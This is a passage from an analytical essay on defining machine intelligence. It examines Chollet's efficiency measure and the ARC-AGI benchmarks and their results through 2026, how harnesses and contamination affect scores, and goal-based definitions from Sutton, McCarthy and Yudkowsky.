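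| Second learner | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.3 = 2.0 |
| Ordinary coin sorter | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 / 1 = 0 |

All three can do the job, but the second learner scores twice as high as the first because it needed half as much help. The coin sorter scores zero because it had nothing left to work out. Ned Block's conversation machine would also score zero, because its table already holds every reply. Legg and Hutter's formula could give such a table a nearly perfect score.

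Chollet's formula has no term for abstraction. The priors and experience measure what the system had to work with, and w(T) measures how much somebody cares about the task. Only the generalisation difficulty concerns the step from particular cases to a rule that covers different ones, and it measures how large that step is, not how the system makes it. If a system reaches the required skill although neither its design nor the simplest reading of its training contained the answer, it must have found a more general rule. The formula avoids the dormitive virtue because it doesn't explain the system's success by a power of abstraction, but it also wouldn't give Ngo the account of cognitive processes he wanted.

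### A puzzle about falling

Pfister and Jud describe the original collection as 1,000 puzzles, of which Chollet published 800 and kept 200 private. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids, an input and an output, and a hidden rule turns one into the other. A grid can have up to thirty cells on each side, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new input and get every cell of the output right. An early review, *On “On the Measure of Intelligence” by F. Chollet (2019)*, describes a puzzle in which objects drop to the bottom of the grid, as if by gravity. A miniature version could look like this, with letters for colours and dashes for empty cells:

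| Row | First input | First output | Second input | Second output | Test input | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | B – – | – – – | – – R | – – – | – G – | – – – |
| Middle | – – – | – – – | Y – – | – – – | – – – | – G – |
| Bottom | – – – | B – – | – – – | Y – R | – B – | – B – |

After the first pair, the rule could be to turn the grid upside down, to move everything down two rows, or to let everything fall. The second pair rules out the first two. Turning the grid upside down would leave Y in the middle row, and moving Y down two rows would take it off the grid. The solver might settle on "send every coloured cell to the bottom row". This fits both examples but fails on the test, because G and B are in the same column and can't both occupy the bottom cell. A solver that treats the cells as solid objects will let G land on top of B. Neither example shows one object landing on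 another, so the solver has to supply that part of the rule.

The puzzles match the definition fairly closely. Each comes with only a handful of examples, which limits the solver's experience. Keeping some puzzles private makes it harder for developers to build in the answers, and each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old ones shouldn't help much.

To deal with the remaining priors, Chollet tried to restrict the puzzles to "core knowledge", which people are born with or acquire very early. The idea comes from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. In *On a measure of intelligence*, the logician Gurevich (2024) lists the four established systems of core knowledge, which represent objects, agents that pursue goals, number, and simple geometry. A puzzle about falling objects requires some of this knowledge but no English or algebra.

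### Looking for the circle

Generalisation difficulty, priors and experience are measured only by comparing the lengths of programs, and skill is a score on a task, so none of them is circular. Any circularity would have to come from the parts of the formula that people supply, which are the scope of tasks, the value of each task, the required level of skill and the probabilities of different courses of training.

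The definition would be circular if its scope consisted of "tasks that require intelligence". ARC Prize has a better rule, which is to choose tasks that people find easy. It applied this rule to a later test made up of small video games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's description of that test, ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them had finished. The players only had to play, and nobody asked them whether a machine was intelligent, so they weren't in Justice Stewart's position. A sceptic could repeat the exercise with ten other people.

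The tasks also have to be new, a word that Ruthenis left undefined. *ARC-AGI-3* used description length to check for novelty. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs put end to end. The test is usable and doesn't rely on anyone's sense of what feels original, although it depends on how good the programmers are at finding short programs. It also compares the games only with one another, so it can't show whether a machine's training included something similar.

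The values are subjective. *On the independence between phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence* (2022), which restates the formula, describes them as the value "we place" on achieving enough skill at a task. Someone who cares only about card games could give every other task a value of 0, and the formula would then measure how efficiently a system learns card games. This is not circular, but two people with different values may rank the same systems differently, as the cook and the ecologist did with summaries of mushrooms.

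The required level of skill can also change a ranking. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen imagines one student who learns quickly until she has mastered 90% of a subject and then slows down, and another who starts slowly but overtakes her at that point. Chen objects that definitions based on learning efficiency assume a constant rate of learning. Chollet's formula doesn't assume this, because it only measures how much help a system needed to reach a fixed level. But the first student will probably do better if that level is 80%, while the second may do better if it is 99%.

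Similarly, one system might do best with carefully ordered lessons and another with examples in no particular order. Whoever decides how likely each course of training is therefore has some influence over which system scores higher.

The measure is therefore not circular. But nobody can calculate it without first making several choices unrelated to description length, and Chollet makes most of them by referring to humans.

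### Why human beings?

One reason for using human priors is fairness. ARC Prize points out that a test in English would disadvantage people who don't know English and machines that hadn't trained on a lot of text. If a machine had extensive knowledge of the task that people lacked, its score would reflect how cleverly its developers had supplied that knowledge. When people and machines start with the same few ideas, differences in performance should come from how they use those ideas.

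The case for a human scope depends on the "no free lunch" theorems, which Pfister and Jud describe as showing that all algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible optimisation problems. For example, someone who has seen the binary digits 0, 0, 0 and predicts another 0 will be right in exactly half of the possible continuations, and so will someone who predicts a 1. A useful measure therefore has to give some problems more weight than others. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple environments. Chollet held that human intelligence is "highly specialized" and that researchers should compare machines with it.

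Pfister and Jud accept that intelligence is useful only in worlds with some regularity, but they don't see why the regularities should be those of the human world. They propose that an agent is more intelligent the more efficiently it achieves more diverse goals, in more diverse worlds, with less knowledge. Their test would put a machine into perhaps ten unfamiliar simulations. In one it might be a robot building a shelter for astronauts on Mars, and in another it might have an alien body and need to make a chemical on a gas planet with four spatial dimensions. Human core knowledge would help little on the gas planet and could even hinder the machine.

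Pfister and Jud also show that core knowledge is less clearly defined than it sounds. Chollet's list includes addition but not the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, although several of the puzzles use them. Some puzzles also use multiplication, which is repeated addition. Division follows from multiplication, and prime numbers follow from division. Infants presumably aren't born knowing about primes, so somebody has to decide where core knowledge stops.

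Their own proposal also needs such decisions. They don't specify how to measure the diversity of worlds or how to weigh it against efficiency, and they acknowledge that human imagination would limit the worlds. A formula could generate the worlds instead, but that would bring back the problem of choosing a reference machine. Chollet's reference point is at least familiar to everyone and available to test.

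Chollet's openness about the human scope is a good answer to the charge of circularity. He assumes that people are intelligent, but any definition has to get a few clear cases right, and an adult learning a card game is one of them. The measure can then be applied to doubtful cases without relying on anyone's impression of the machine. He does, however, concede that the measure isn't universal. A machine might learn to predict the behaviour of bacteria with extraordinary efficiency and get no credit, because the scope contains no such task. This doesn't matter if the question is whether machines can learn whatever people can learn, but anyone who wants to know what intelligence is, in humans, machines or anything else, will have to accept Chollet's view that there is no answer without a scope.

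The measure may also not fit human beings well. Chen points to studies in which children learn better than adults, which by this measure would mean that people become less intelligent as they grow up. The formula might make this worse, because whatever an adult already knows about a task counts as priors. ARC Prize can reply that it is interested in fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, and not in accumulated knowledge. This is a reasonable choice, but the ordinary word "intelligence" covers more.

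Chen also objects that machines would already count as far more intelligent than people, because they can learn hundreds of thousands of items in a short time. This seems mistaken, because the formula counts how much relevant information a system needs, not how fast it takes it in.

### Problems with the formula

Gurevich likes the definition in words but finds the formula unconvincing. His main objection is that the formula, like universal intelligence, depends on the choice of programming language. He takes a simple version of generalisation difficulty, which leaves out the system's starting state, and supposes that the two description lengths are 1 and 100, so the difficulty is 0.01. In another language, both lengths might be a million greater. The difficulty would then be 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, which is almost 1, so the same task would go from nearly the easiest possible to nearly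 the hardest.

This is a serious problem for puzzles like the one about falling, because their rules are short. Some languages might have a single instruction that makes objects fall until they hit something. The shortest program for the two examples would then be that instruction, which also solves the test, so the difficulty would be about 0. In a language that can only move cells to a numbered row, the shortest program for the examples would fail on the test, and the difficulty would be much higher. Gurevich allows that researchers could agree on one language with as little built-in information as possible, but they would still have to agree on what counts as little.

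Even with an agreed language, nobody can calculate K in general. Gurevich adds that no program can approximate it to within a fixed number of bits for every string. Researchers would also need to know how much of a puzzle's solution is already present in a network with billions of numerical settings, or in a person. Gurevich thinks Chollet's formula works better as inspiration than as a foundation, and notes that Chollet proves no theorems with it.

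The worked example has a further problem. The second learner started with a tenth of the solution, took in another fifth and ended up able to sort coins, which leaves seven tenths unexplained. A deterministic program can't have supplied the missing information by generalising, because in the theory of Kolmogorov complexity such a program can add almost no information to what it contains and receives. If the learner had ended up with the shortest solution, its priors and experience would have had to add up to about 1. The figures are possible only if the learner made a lucky random guess, or found a different adequate program from which the shortest one can't easily be recovered. Generalising seems to be largely about using information well, and K measures only how much information there is.

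The 2022 restatement extends the scope to every task possible in our universe, and concludes that any practical score can only be a lower bound on a system's true intelligence. That would follow if the measure added the scores for different tasks together, but it averages them. An average can fall when more tasks are included, so a system tested only on the tasks it does best could get a score that is too high.

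Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant for his opinion, and Valiant wanted to know what real phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. Valiant thinks the everyday idea of intelligence is too broad for any model to match, so whoever proposes a model should say what important thing it captures. Chollet's answer is the ability to learn unfamiliar skills without much help. Gurevich doubts that intelligence consists only of this ability, but he finds it hard to deny that the ability is a sign of intelligence.

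### Why an ARC score isn't a value of the formula

A score on the original puzzles is the percentage that a system solves. Someone would have to estimate the difficulty of each puzzle and divide it by the solver's priors and experience to turn that score into a value of Chollet's formula. The percentage leaves all of these out, so two systems with the same score could differ greatly in intelligence as he defines it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of attempts on the puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

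Pfister and Jud explain how a system could solve the puzzles without much of the ability they are meant to test. Programmers write a library of operations based on core knowledge, such as "reflect the grid" or "recolour the largest object", and the computer tries combinations of them. With 50 operations there are only 125,000 ways to choose three in a row. The computer can check each combination against the examples before it submits anything, so it needs no insight into which one is likely to be right. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, used this kind of search. Pfister and Jud point out that people rarely get to test thousands of solutions in ordinary life. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine, for example, spoils the drink. Some later contestants trained their systems on large numbers of artificial puzzles, and the contest rules didn't count the resources used for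 that training.

Pfister and Jud describe each puzzle as a search for the simplest rule that fits the examples. If they are right, that rule also solves the test in many of the puzzles, and Chollet's formula gives those puzzles a generalisation difficulty of about 0. Anyone who solved one would score about 0 for it. Chollet could avoid this by treating the whole collection as a single task, with the public puzzles as training and the private ones as the test. The difficulty would then lie in coping with new rules. But the result would depend heavily on how different the private puzzles were from the public ones, and the designers decide that.

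*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the designers keep substantial control over the tasks and their revision, and warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstraction puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. This is more of a danger for the test than for Chollet's definition, which applies to any specified scope, including one without coloured grids.

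*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) objects that success on a benchmark can't show how a system succeeded. For example, developers could generate every grid pattern that fits the format and pay people to label the ones that agree with core knowledge. A machine that drew on those labels could do well, but people would have done much of the thinking. In principle, Chollet's formula accounts for the labels as priors or experience, but the percentage of puzzles solved doesn't.

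The later video games come closer to the definition. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the score depends on how many moves a system makes compared with the number made by a capable human player who is also new to the game. If the person needs 10 moves and the machine needs 100, the machine gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. Moves are a rough measure of experience, so a system can no longer get full marks by trying everything. But the score still doesn't account for what the system knew before it started or how much computation it uses between moves.

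## What happened when machines passed the abstraction tests?

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on the first ARC-AGI test, 95.8% on the second and 100% on the third, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The tests were the most prominent attempt to turn an abstraction-based idea of intelligence into something a machine could pass or fail, though the scores aren't values of Chollet's formula. A critic of such definitions would expect their supporters to raise the standard as soon as a machine met it. ARC Prize has replaced its test twice and is preparing a fourth, but it warned early on that a pass would not prove AGI.

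### Two rounds of grid puzzles

The original puzzles remained hard for machines for about five years. The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner's search program solved about 20% of the private puzzles. Language models did worse. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. The best score in the 2024 contest was 53.5%, from a team whose network kept training during the test.

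In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI. With about 172 times as much computation it scored 87.5%, but this cost about $4,560 per puzzle, compared with the roughly $5 ARC Prize had paid people. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough but did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He said AGI will have arrived when nobody can create any more tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI".

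ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but combined several rules in each puzzle, so that people took about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people with no training could solve every puzzle, while the best of 1,455 teams in that year's contest scored 24%. Commercial models scored higher than the contestants, who were limited to much less computing power. By the end of the year Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54% inside a program that made it check and revise its answers. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the contest that ended in December 2026, and that the winner scored 91.25%.

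Some of this progress may have come from practice on similar puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while working on a grid of numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the colours ARC puzzles use, but nobody had given the model the colour code or mentioned ARC, so its training data presumably included many ARC puzzles. Developers can also have a model repeatedly invent new puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, a "new" test puzzle may closely resemble ones the model has trained on. ARC Prize couldn't tell whether developers had done this on purpose, or how much it had helped.

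Practice can't explain every success, though. CompressARC, a program by Isaac Liao, has only 76,000 adjustable settings and no earlier training. It starts each puzzle with random settings and searches for the shortest description it can find of the examples. It solved about 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which is no better than the 2020 winner, but it had no library of hand-written operations to search.

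### Games without instructions

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 with a completely different format. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to sixteen colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo an action or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. ARC Prize tells a model only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The player has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan a route to it. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes are no advantage.

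Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They aimed for random button-pressing to solve each level after the tutorial no more than once in 10,000 tries. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately different, so that practising on the public ones won't help much.

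ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, where they made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. It says that humans can solve 100% of the games it kept, but a game needed only two finishers out of ten to be considered, so a typical person may not finish them all. The public games are the easy ones, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on them.

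When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Two months later, in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games to see why newer models were still scoring under 1%. Many of the failures look like failures of abstraction. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 moves on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The first level could be completed despite this mistake, but the second required pushing and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered. ARC Prize concluded that Opus tended to compress what it saw into a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea without settling on it.

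The scores then rose very quickly:

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 87.5% | – | – |
| November 2025 | Best contest entry | – | 24% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

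The figure in the last column jumps from 7.8% to 99.9% partly because the test conditions changed, and that change was disputed.

### Fewer moves than people

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, the version of GPT-6 that took the test, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. The median covers only the players who completed the level, so the comparison, if anything, favors people.

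ARC Prize had thought that machines might learn to finish the games but would still need many more moves than people, because they would have to explore more. Programs that try everything still do. But once Astra had figured out how a game worked, it usually needed no more moves than a person.

Its notes give some idea of how. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". This reduces the 4,096 coloured cells on the screen to a turn number, a position, a direction and the fact that the character isn't carrying anything. In another game it invented a shorthand for the lengths of various mechanisms and the order in which to extend or retract them. This is abstraction in the ordinary sense. No one had to decide whether the notes looked intelligent, because the score depended on the moves.

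But moves are only one thing a player can be economical with. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. People cost about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 if they finished. By that standard they were still much more efficient than Astra. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that reducing data, time, computation and risk to a count of actions is an "opinionated" decision, and it was one that turned out to favour the machine. (It made sense for a different reason, since moves mean the same thing for a person and a program, while dollars don't.)

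### What the harness contributes

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. A harness is the software around the model that passes it the game's state, carries out its moves, and controls what it can remember and which tools it can use.

ARC Prize originally refused to let developers use special harnesses for its official scores because it had seen how much a custom-built one could change a result. On one game, a harness from a team at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, while on another game the same harness left it at 0%. The organisers concluded that such a score partly measures the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness.

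In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the official harness was distorting the results. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings that its own products use, which keep the reasoning and summarise old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much.

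Chollet largely accepted the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but allows general settings that any customer can use. ARC Prize now publishes two scores, one with its standard harness, which lets a model carry forward any notes it writes, and one with a "provider adapter", which uses the memory features that the developer designed for the model. Astra got 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

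Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses, and that the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%. That is still about an eightfold improvement in two months.

The gap between Astra's two scores is harder to interpret. OpenAI's adapter contains no information about the games, so it can't have supplied the answers. The obvious explanation is that Astra could work out the rules but kept losing its reasoning between moves under the standard harness. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also play badly, and we wouldn't conclude that she was incapable of abstraction.

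ARC Prize nevertheless thinks that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness. This view has some merit, because a player who can keep only her notes has to separate what is relevant from what isn't when deciding what to write down. The lower score may therefore reveal a weakness in abstraction that the adapter hides. Lost reasoning doesn't seem to fully explain the difference in scores. When the testers set Astra's reasoning effort to "none", it still got 96.7% with the adapter and only 35.2% without. If that setting left no private reasoning to preserve, the adapter must have helped in some other way, perhaps through its summaries of earlier play.

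Defining a system's intelligence is difficult because we have to decide what counts as part of the system. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a harness that had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened on the screen, and use it to plan. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 99% on the public games, although neither model had changed. Whether the models could already abstract well enough to win depends on whether we count the harness's instructions as part of the system. Under Chollet's formula, the harness would at least count among the system's priors.

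In December, scores still differed between harnesses. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter, and that Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the standard harness, 81.2%. Contest entrants, by contrast, can build whatever they like as long as it runs offline. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry whose agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. It scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the contest's public leaderboards. Frieder credits many separate design and training choices rather than any single component, which gives little support to the hope that the tests would isolate one power of abstraction.

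### Right answers from unintended rules

A system can also solve a puzzle without finding the rule its designer had in mind, as Opus did when it finished a level with a false theory of clicking. Mitchell and her colleagues have studied this with ConceptARC, a collection of simpler puzzles in the ARC format. It covers sixteen concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with several variations on each. Their paper *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) found that GPT-4 had no robust humanlike ability to abstract. By 2025 the leading models were solving about as many of the puzzles as people did, so her group began to study how the models solved them.

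In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 ConceptARC puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They asked the models for the finished grid and the rule in words, then sorted the rules by whether they matched what the puzzle designers intended, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or didn't fit the examples.

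In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. It fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test. In another puzzle, the solver has to pick the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colour numbers that occurred least often and choose the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

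When the grids were given as numbers, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, slightly more than the 73% that people had managed in an earlier study. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 27% of Gemini's and about 19% of Claude's, compared with about 7% of people's. People tended to describe objects and shapes, while the models more often described cells, rows and numerical values.

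The comparison isn't perfect. The people saw coloured pictures and the models saw numbers, and Beger and colleagues admit that people might take similar shortcuts if they had only the numbers. The team also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that accompanied people's correct answers. A model may not have used the rule it stated, but in over 90% of the cases the team examined, the rule at least matched the grid.

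The problem was reversed when the models were given pictures. Even with programming tools, o3 produced the right grid for only 29.2% of the puzzles, but it stated the intended rule for 40%. It often identified the rule and then failed to draw the grid correctly. Marking only the grid would miss these cases, just as it misses the lucky shortcuts.

Beger and colleagues say that an unintended rule isn't incorrect. The designers think of the colour numbers as arbitrary labels, but a model that receives only numbers has no particular reason to treat them that way. Goodman would say that the model's rule and the designers' rule rely on different respects in which the grids are alike. The researchers know of no objective or automatic way to sort the rules, so they did it by hand, and pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of a sample. That is much better than "I know it when I see it", although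 the annotators were judging whether a rule matched a human intention.

A test that relies less on the designers' intentions is to check whether a rule still works after a change that shouldn't matter. If someone renumbers the colours, a rule about the middle of the row still works, but a rule about small numbers may not. In preliminary experiments on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the same team found signs that models depended too heavily on the standard numbering.

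Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) followed up with *ConceptARC at Scale*, generating 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each instead of the usual few. The best of the openly available models they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. The two percentages would be about the same if a model got each rule either completely right or completely wrong, whereas a model whose mistakes fell at random would solve all ten grids only about 1% of the time. The models seem to fall between these cases, often finding a rule that is nearly right or making mistakes in applying a correct one.

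Mondorf and colleagues also looked at how the models represented the puzzles internally. Puzzles that involved the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, had similar representations even when their rules were quite different. Puzzles about the same concept, such as "inside and outside", mostly did not, although a person who read through the collection could name the intended concept 96.75% of the time. The models had therefore formed abstractions that held across many puzzles, but not the ones the collection was built around.

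Neither study included a system as capable as Astra. The newer games are probably less open to this kind of shortcut, because a player with a false theory tends to get stuck a level or two later. A player whose theories were badly wrong would struggle to win nearly every game in fewer moves than people do, but Astra's theories may still not resemble a person's.

### Did the bar move?

*ARC-AGI-3* defined beating the test as matching or exceeding people's action efficiency, on average, in private games the system had never seen. Astra did this almost perfectly with the adapter. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", while OpenAI proclaimed the AGI era. The organisers explained that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. They are considering how to test open-ended innovation and plan to launch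 ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to measure what they call the "invention gap".

To a critic, this will look like a repeat of what happened with chess. In 2019 Chollet argued that his puzzles could measure "a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence". Machines learned to solve them, and harder puzzles took their place. The organisers then picked action efficiency to distinguish people from machines, and when it didn't, they started looking for something else. They also choose each new test partly because current machines fail it, and would keep working on it until machines did, so a low score at launch is not much of a discovery. *ARC-AGI-3* itself describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target".

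The organisers can reply that they never said a pass would be enough. When o3 did well on the original puzzles in 2024, Chollet denied that it was, and said he had been denying it all year. ARC Prize repeated the warning when it launched the games. On this view, each test is a necessary condition, like the eyesight test for a pilot's licence, which a candidate must pass but which doesn't show that she can fly. The interest in innovation also predates Astra's success. In its review of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize said that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were science fiction.

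The dates support the organisers here. They changed the tests, but they didn't go back on a promise, and Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition is the same as it was in 2019. But meeting a series of necessary conditions never establishes that a machine *is* generally intelligent. Only Chollet's rule about easy tasks could do that, and it requires that people can no longer think of a task that is easy for them and defeats the machine. Anyone can check such a task once somebody finds it, but if nobody finds one, either there are none left or the designers haven't been ingenious enough. One person might give up after a month and declare that AGI has arrived, while another might keep looking for years.

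ARC-AGI-4 could also be hard to reconcile with the rule. People who finished an ARC-AGI-3 game typically needed about eight minutes, but most people never invent anything important. The new tasks will still be "easy for regular humans" if they require small inventions that ordinary testers can manage. But if they require ideas that hardly anyone would have, a machine could fail them and still be able to learn everything an ordinary person can.

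## Can intelligence be defined without goals or motivation?

ARC Prize told every model that played ARC-AGI-3 to win, so a perfect score wouldn't show whether a machine has any goals when nobody gives it one. Some people who define intelligence by abstraction would leave that question aside, while others think a definition without goals leaves out something essential to intelligence.

The two sides often talk past each other, because the dispute runs together three claims:

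- **The measurement claim:** intelligence is measured by success at goals, whoever the goals belong to.
- **The possession claim:** an intelligent system must have goals.
- **The motivation claim:** an intelligent system must be moved to pursue its goals, and not merely be able to reach them when asked.

A taxi ride illustrates the difference between performing a task well, having a goal and being motivated. Passengers can judge a navigation app by whether its directions lead to the right address, although the app does not have the goal of getting there. A driverless taxi arguably does have that goal during the trip, since it will find a way round a closed road. A human driver has the same goal, but she also has a motive for working, such as paying the rent.

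### Better and worse

*What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". "Computational part" excludes muscles, tools and money. Two explorers may plan an expedition equally well even if only one of them can afford the boat. McCarthy thought that people, many animals and some machines had intelligence of various kinds and degrees. His definition commits him to measuring intelligence against goals, but he didn't say that the goals had to be the system's own.

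Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, called having a goal "the essence of intelligence" in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025) and said that anything without goals is just "a behaving system". He argued that without a goal, nothing counts as doing better or worse. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward. When a language model produces a sentence, he said, nothing defines the right thing to say, so the model can't get feedback on whether its sentence was right.

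Patel suggested that language models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Sutton answered that this wasn't a real goal, because predicting the tokens doesn't influence them. Patel then mentioned the models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a system doing mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof, and that in some way people give it that goal.

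Sutton's argument shows that somebody needs a standard of success, but it needn't be the system itself. A spelling checker is better or worse by the standards of the people who use it. One commenter under *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* made the same point about McCarthy's definition by imagining an intelligent servant whose goals come from someone else. Sutton himself mentions predicting the world, which hardly seems to need a goal, because what happens next determines whether a prediction is right. Somebody still has to decide which predictions are worth making, as the cook and the ecologist did with their mushrooms. But another commenter argued that a system could learn powerful abstractions without any rewards, only by reducing its prediction errors, because it would have to compress its data.

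Sutton also has a practical reason for putting the goal inside the machine. In *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence* (2001) and some short essays that followed it, he argued that an AI system can maintain knowledge only as far as it can check that knowledge without human help. If a robot recognises chairs with a visual detector, people have to correct its mistakes. If it can also try to sit down, and can tell whether it succeeded, it can improve its own concept of a "sittable thing". The goal of sitting supplies the standard of relevance that an abstraction needs. This is a good reason to give goals to machines that have to learn on their own. But it concerns how a machine becomes and stays intelligent, and such conditions don't automatically belong in a definition, just as food isn't part of the meaning of "strong" even though people must eat to become strong.

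Sutton's more recent wording is milder. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he called having a goal a "central part of intelligence", and the introduction reports his view that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. If language models have that quarter without having goals, a goal must be one component of intelligence among several rather than its essence.

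### Intelligence as steering

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to put numbers on the idea of achieving goals. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he describes an intelligent system as one that steers the world towards outcomes it prefers, and he measures how small a target it hits. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Rank all the possible outcomes by the system's preferences.
2. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one it achieved.
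3. Divide by the total number of outcomes, which gives the chance of doing as well by picking at random.
4. Express that chance in bits, so that one chance in two is 1 bit, one in four is 2 bits, and so on.

Suppose a machine sets ten switches, which have 1,024 possible settings, and reaches the one that ranks fourth by its preferences. Four settings are at least that good, so the chance of doing as well at random is 4 in 1,024, or 1 in 256. That is 8 bits of optimisation power. If the machine had the opposite preferences, 1,021 settings would be at least as good, and its score would be about 0.004 bits. The switches are in the same positions in both cases, so the difference in score comes entirely from whose preferences the tester uses.

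Yudkowsky knew that this was only part of a definition. One commenter objected that the figure doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so a machine that tries every setting and keeps the best scores the same 10 bits as one that finds the best setting immediately. Another asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth, since rich people also achieve unlikely goals. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, an exposition of Yudkowsky's view, answers that if Bill Gates gave its writer ten billion dollars, the writer could achieve many more goals but would be no more intelligent. The remedy is to divide optimisation power by the resources used. Yudkowsky's complete definition is "efficient cross-domain optimization".

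The word "efficient" accounts for the ten billion dollars, as McCarthy's "computational part" already did, but simply dividing the bits achieved by the resources used gives odd results. A device that achieved half as many bits as a person with a thousandth of the resources would count as five hundred times as intelligent. According to a summary in a rerun of *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a tester could instead divide by the optimisation that went into building the system. This comes close to Chollet's treatment of priors, and would lower the score of a coin sorter whose engineers had done most of the optimisation.

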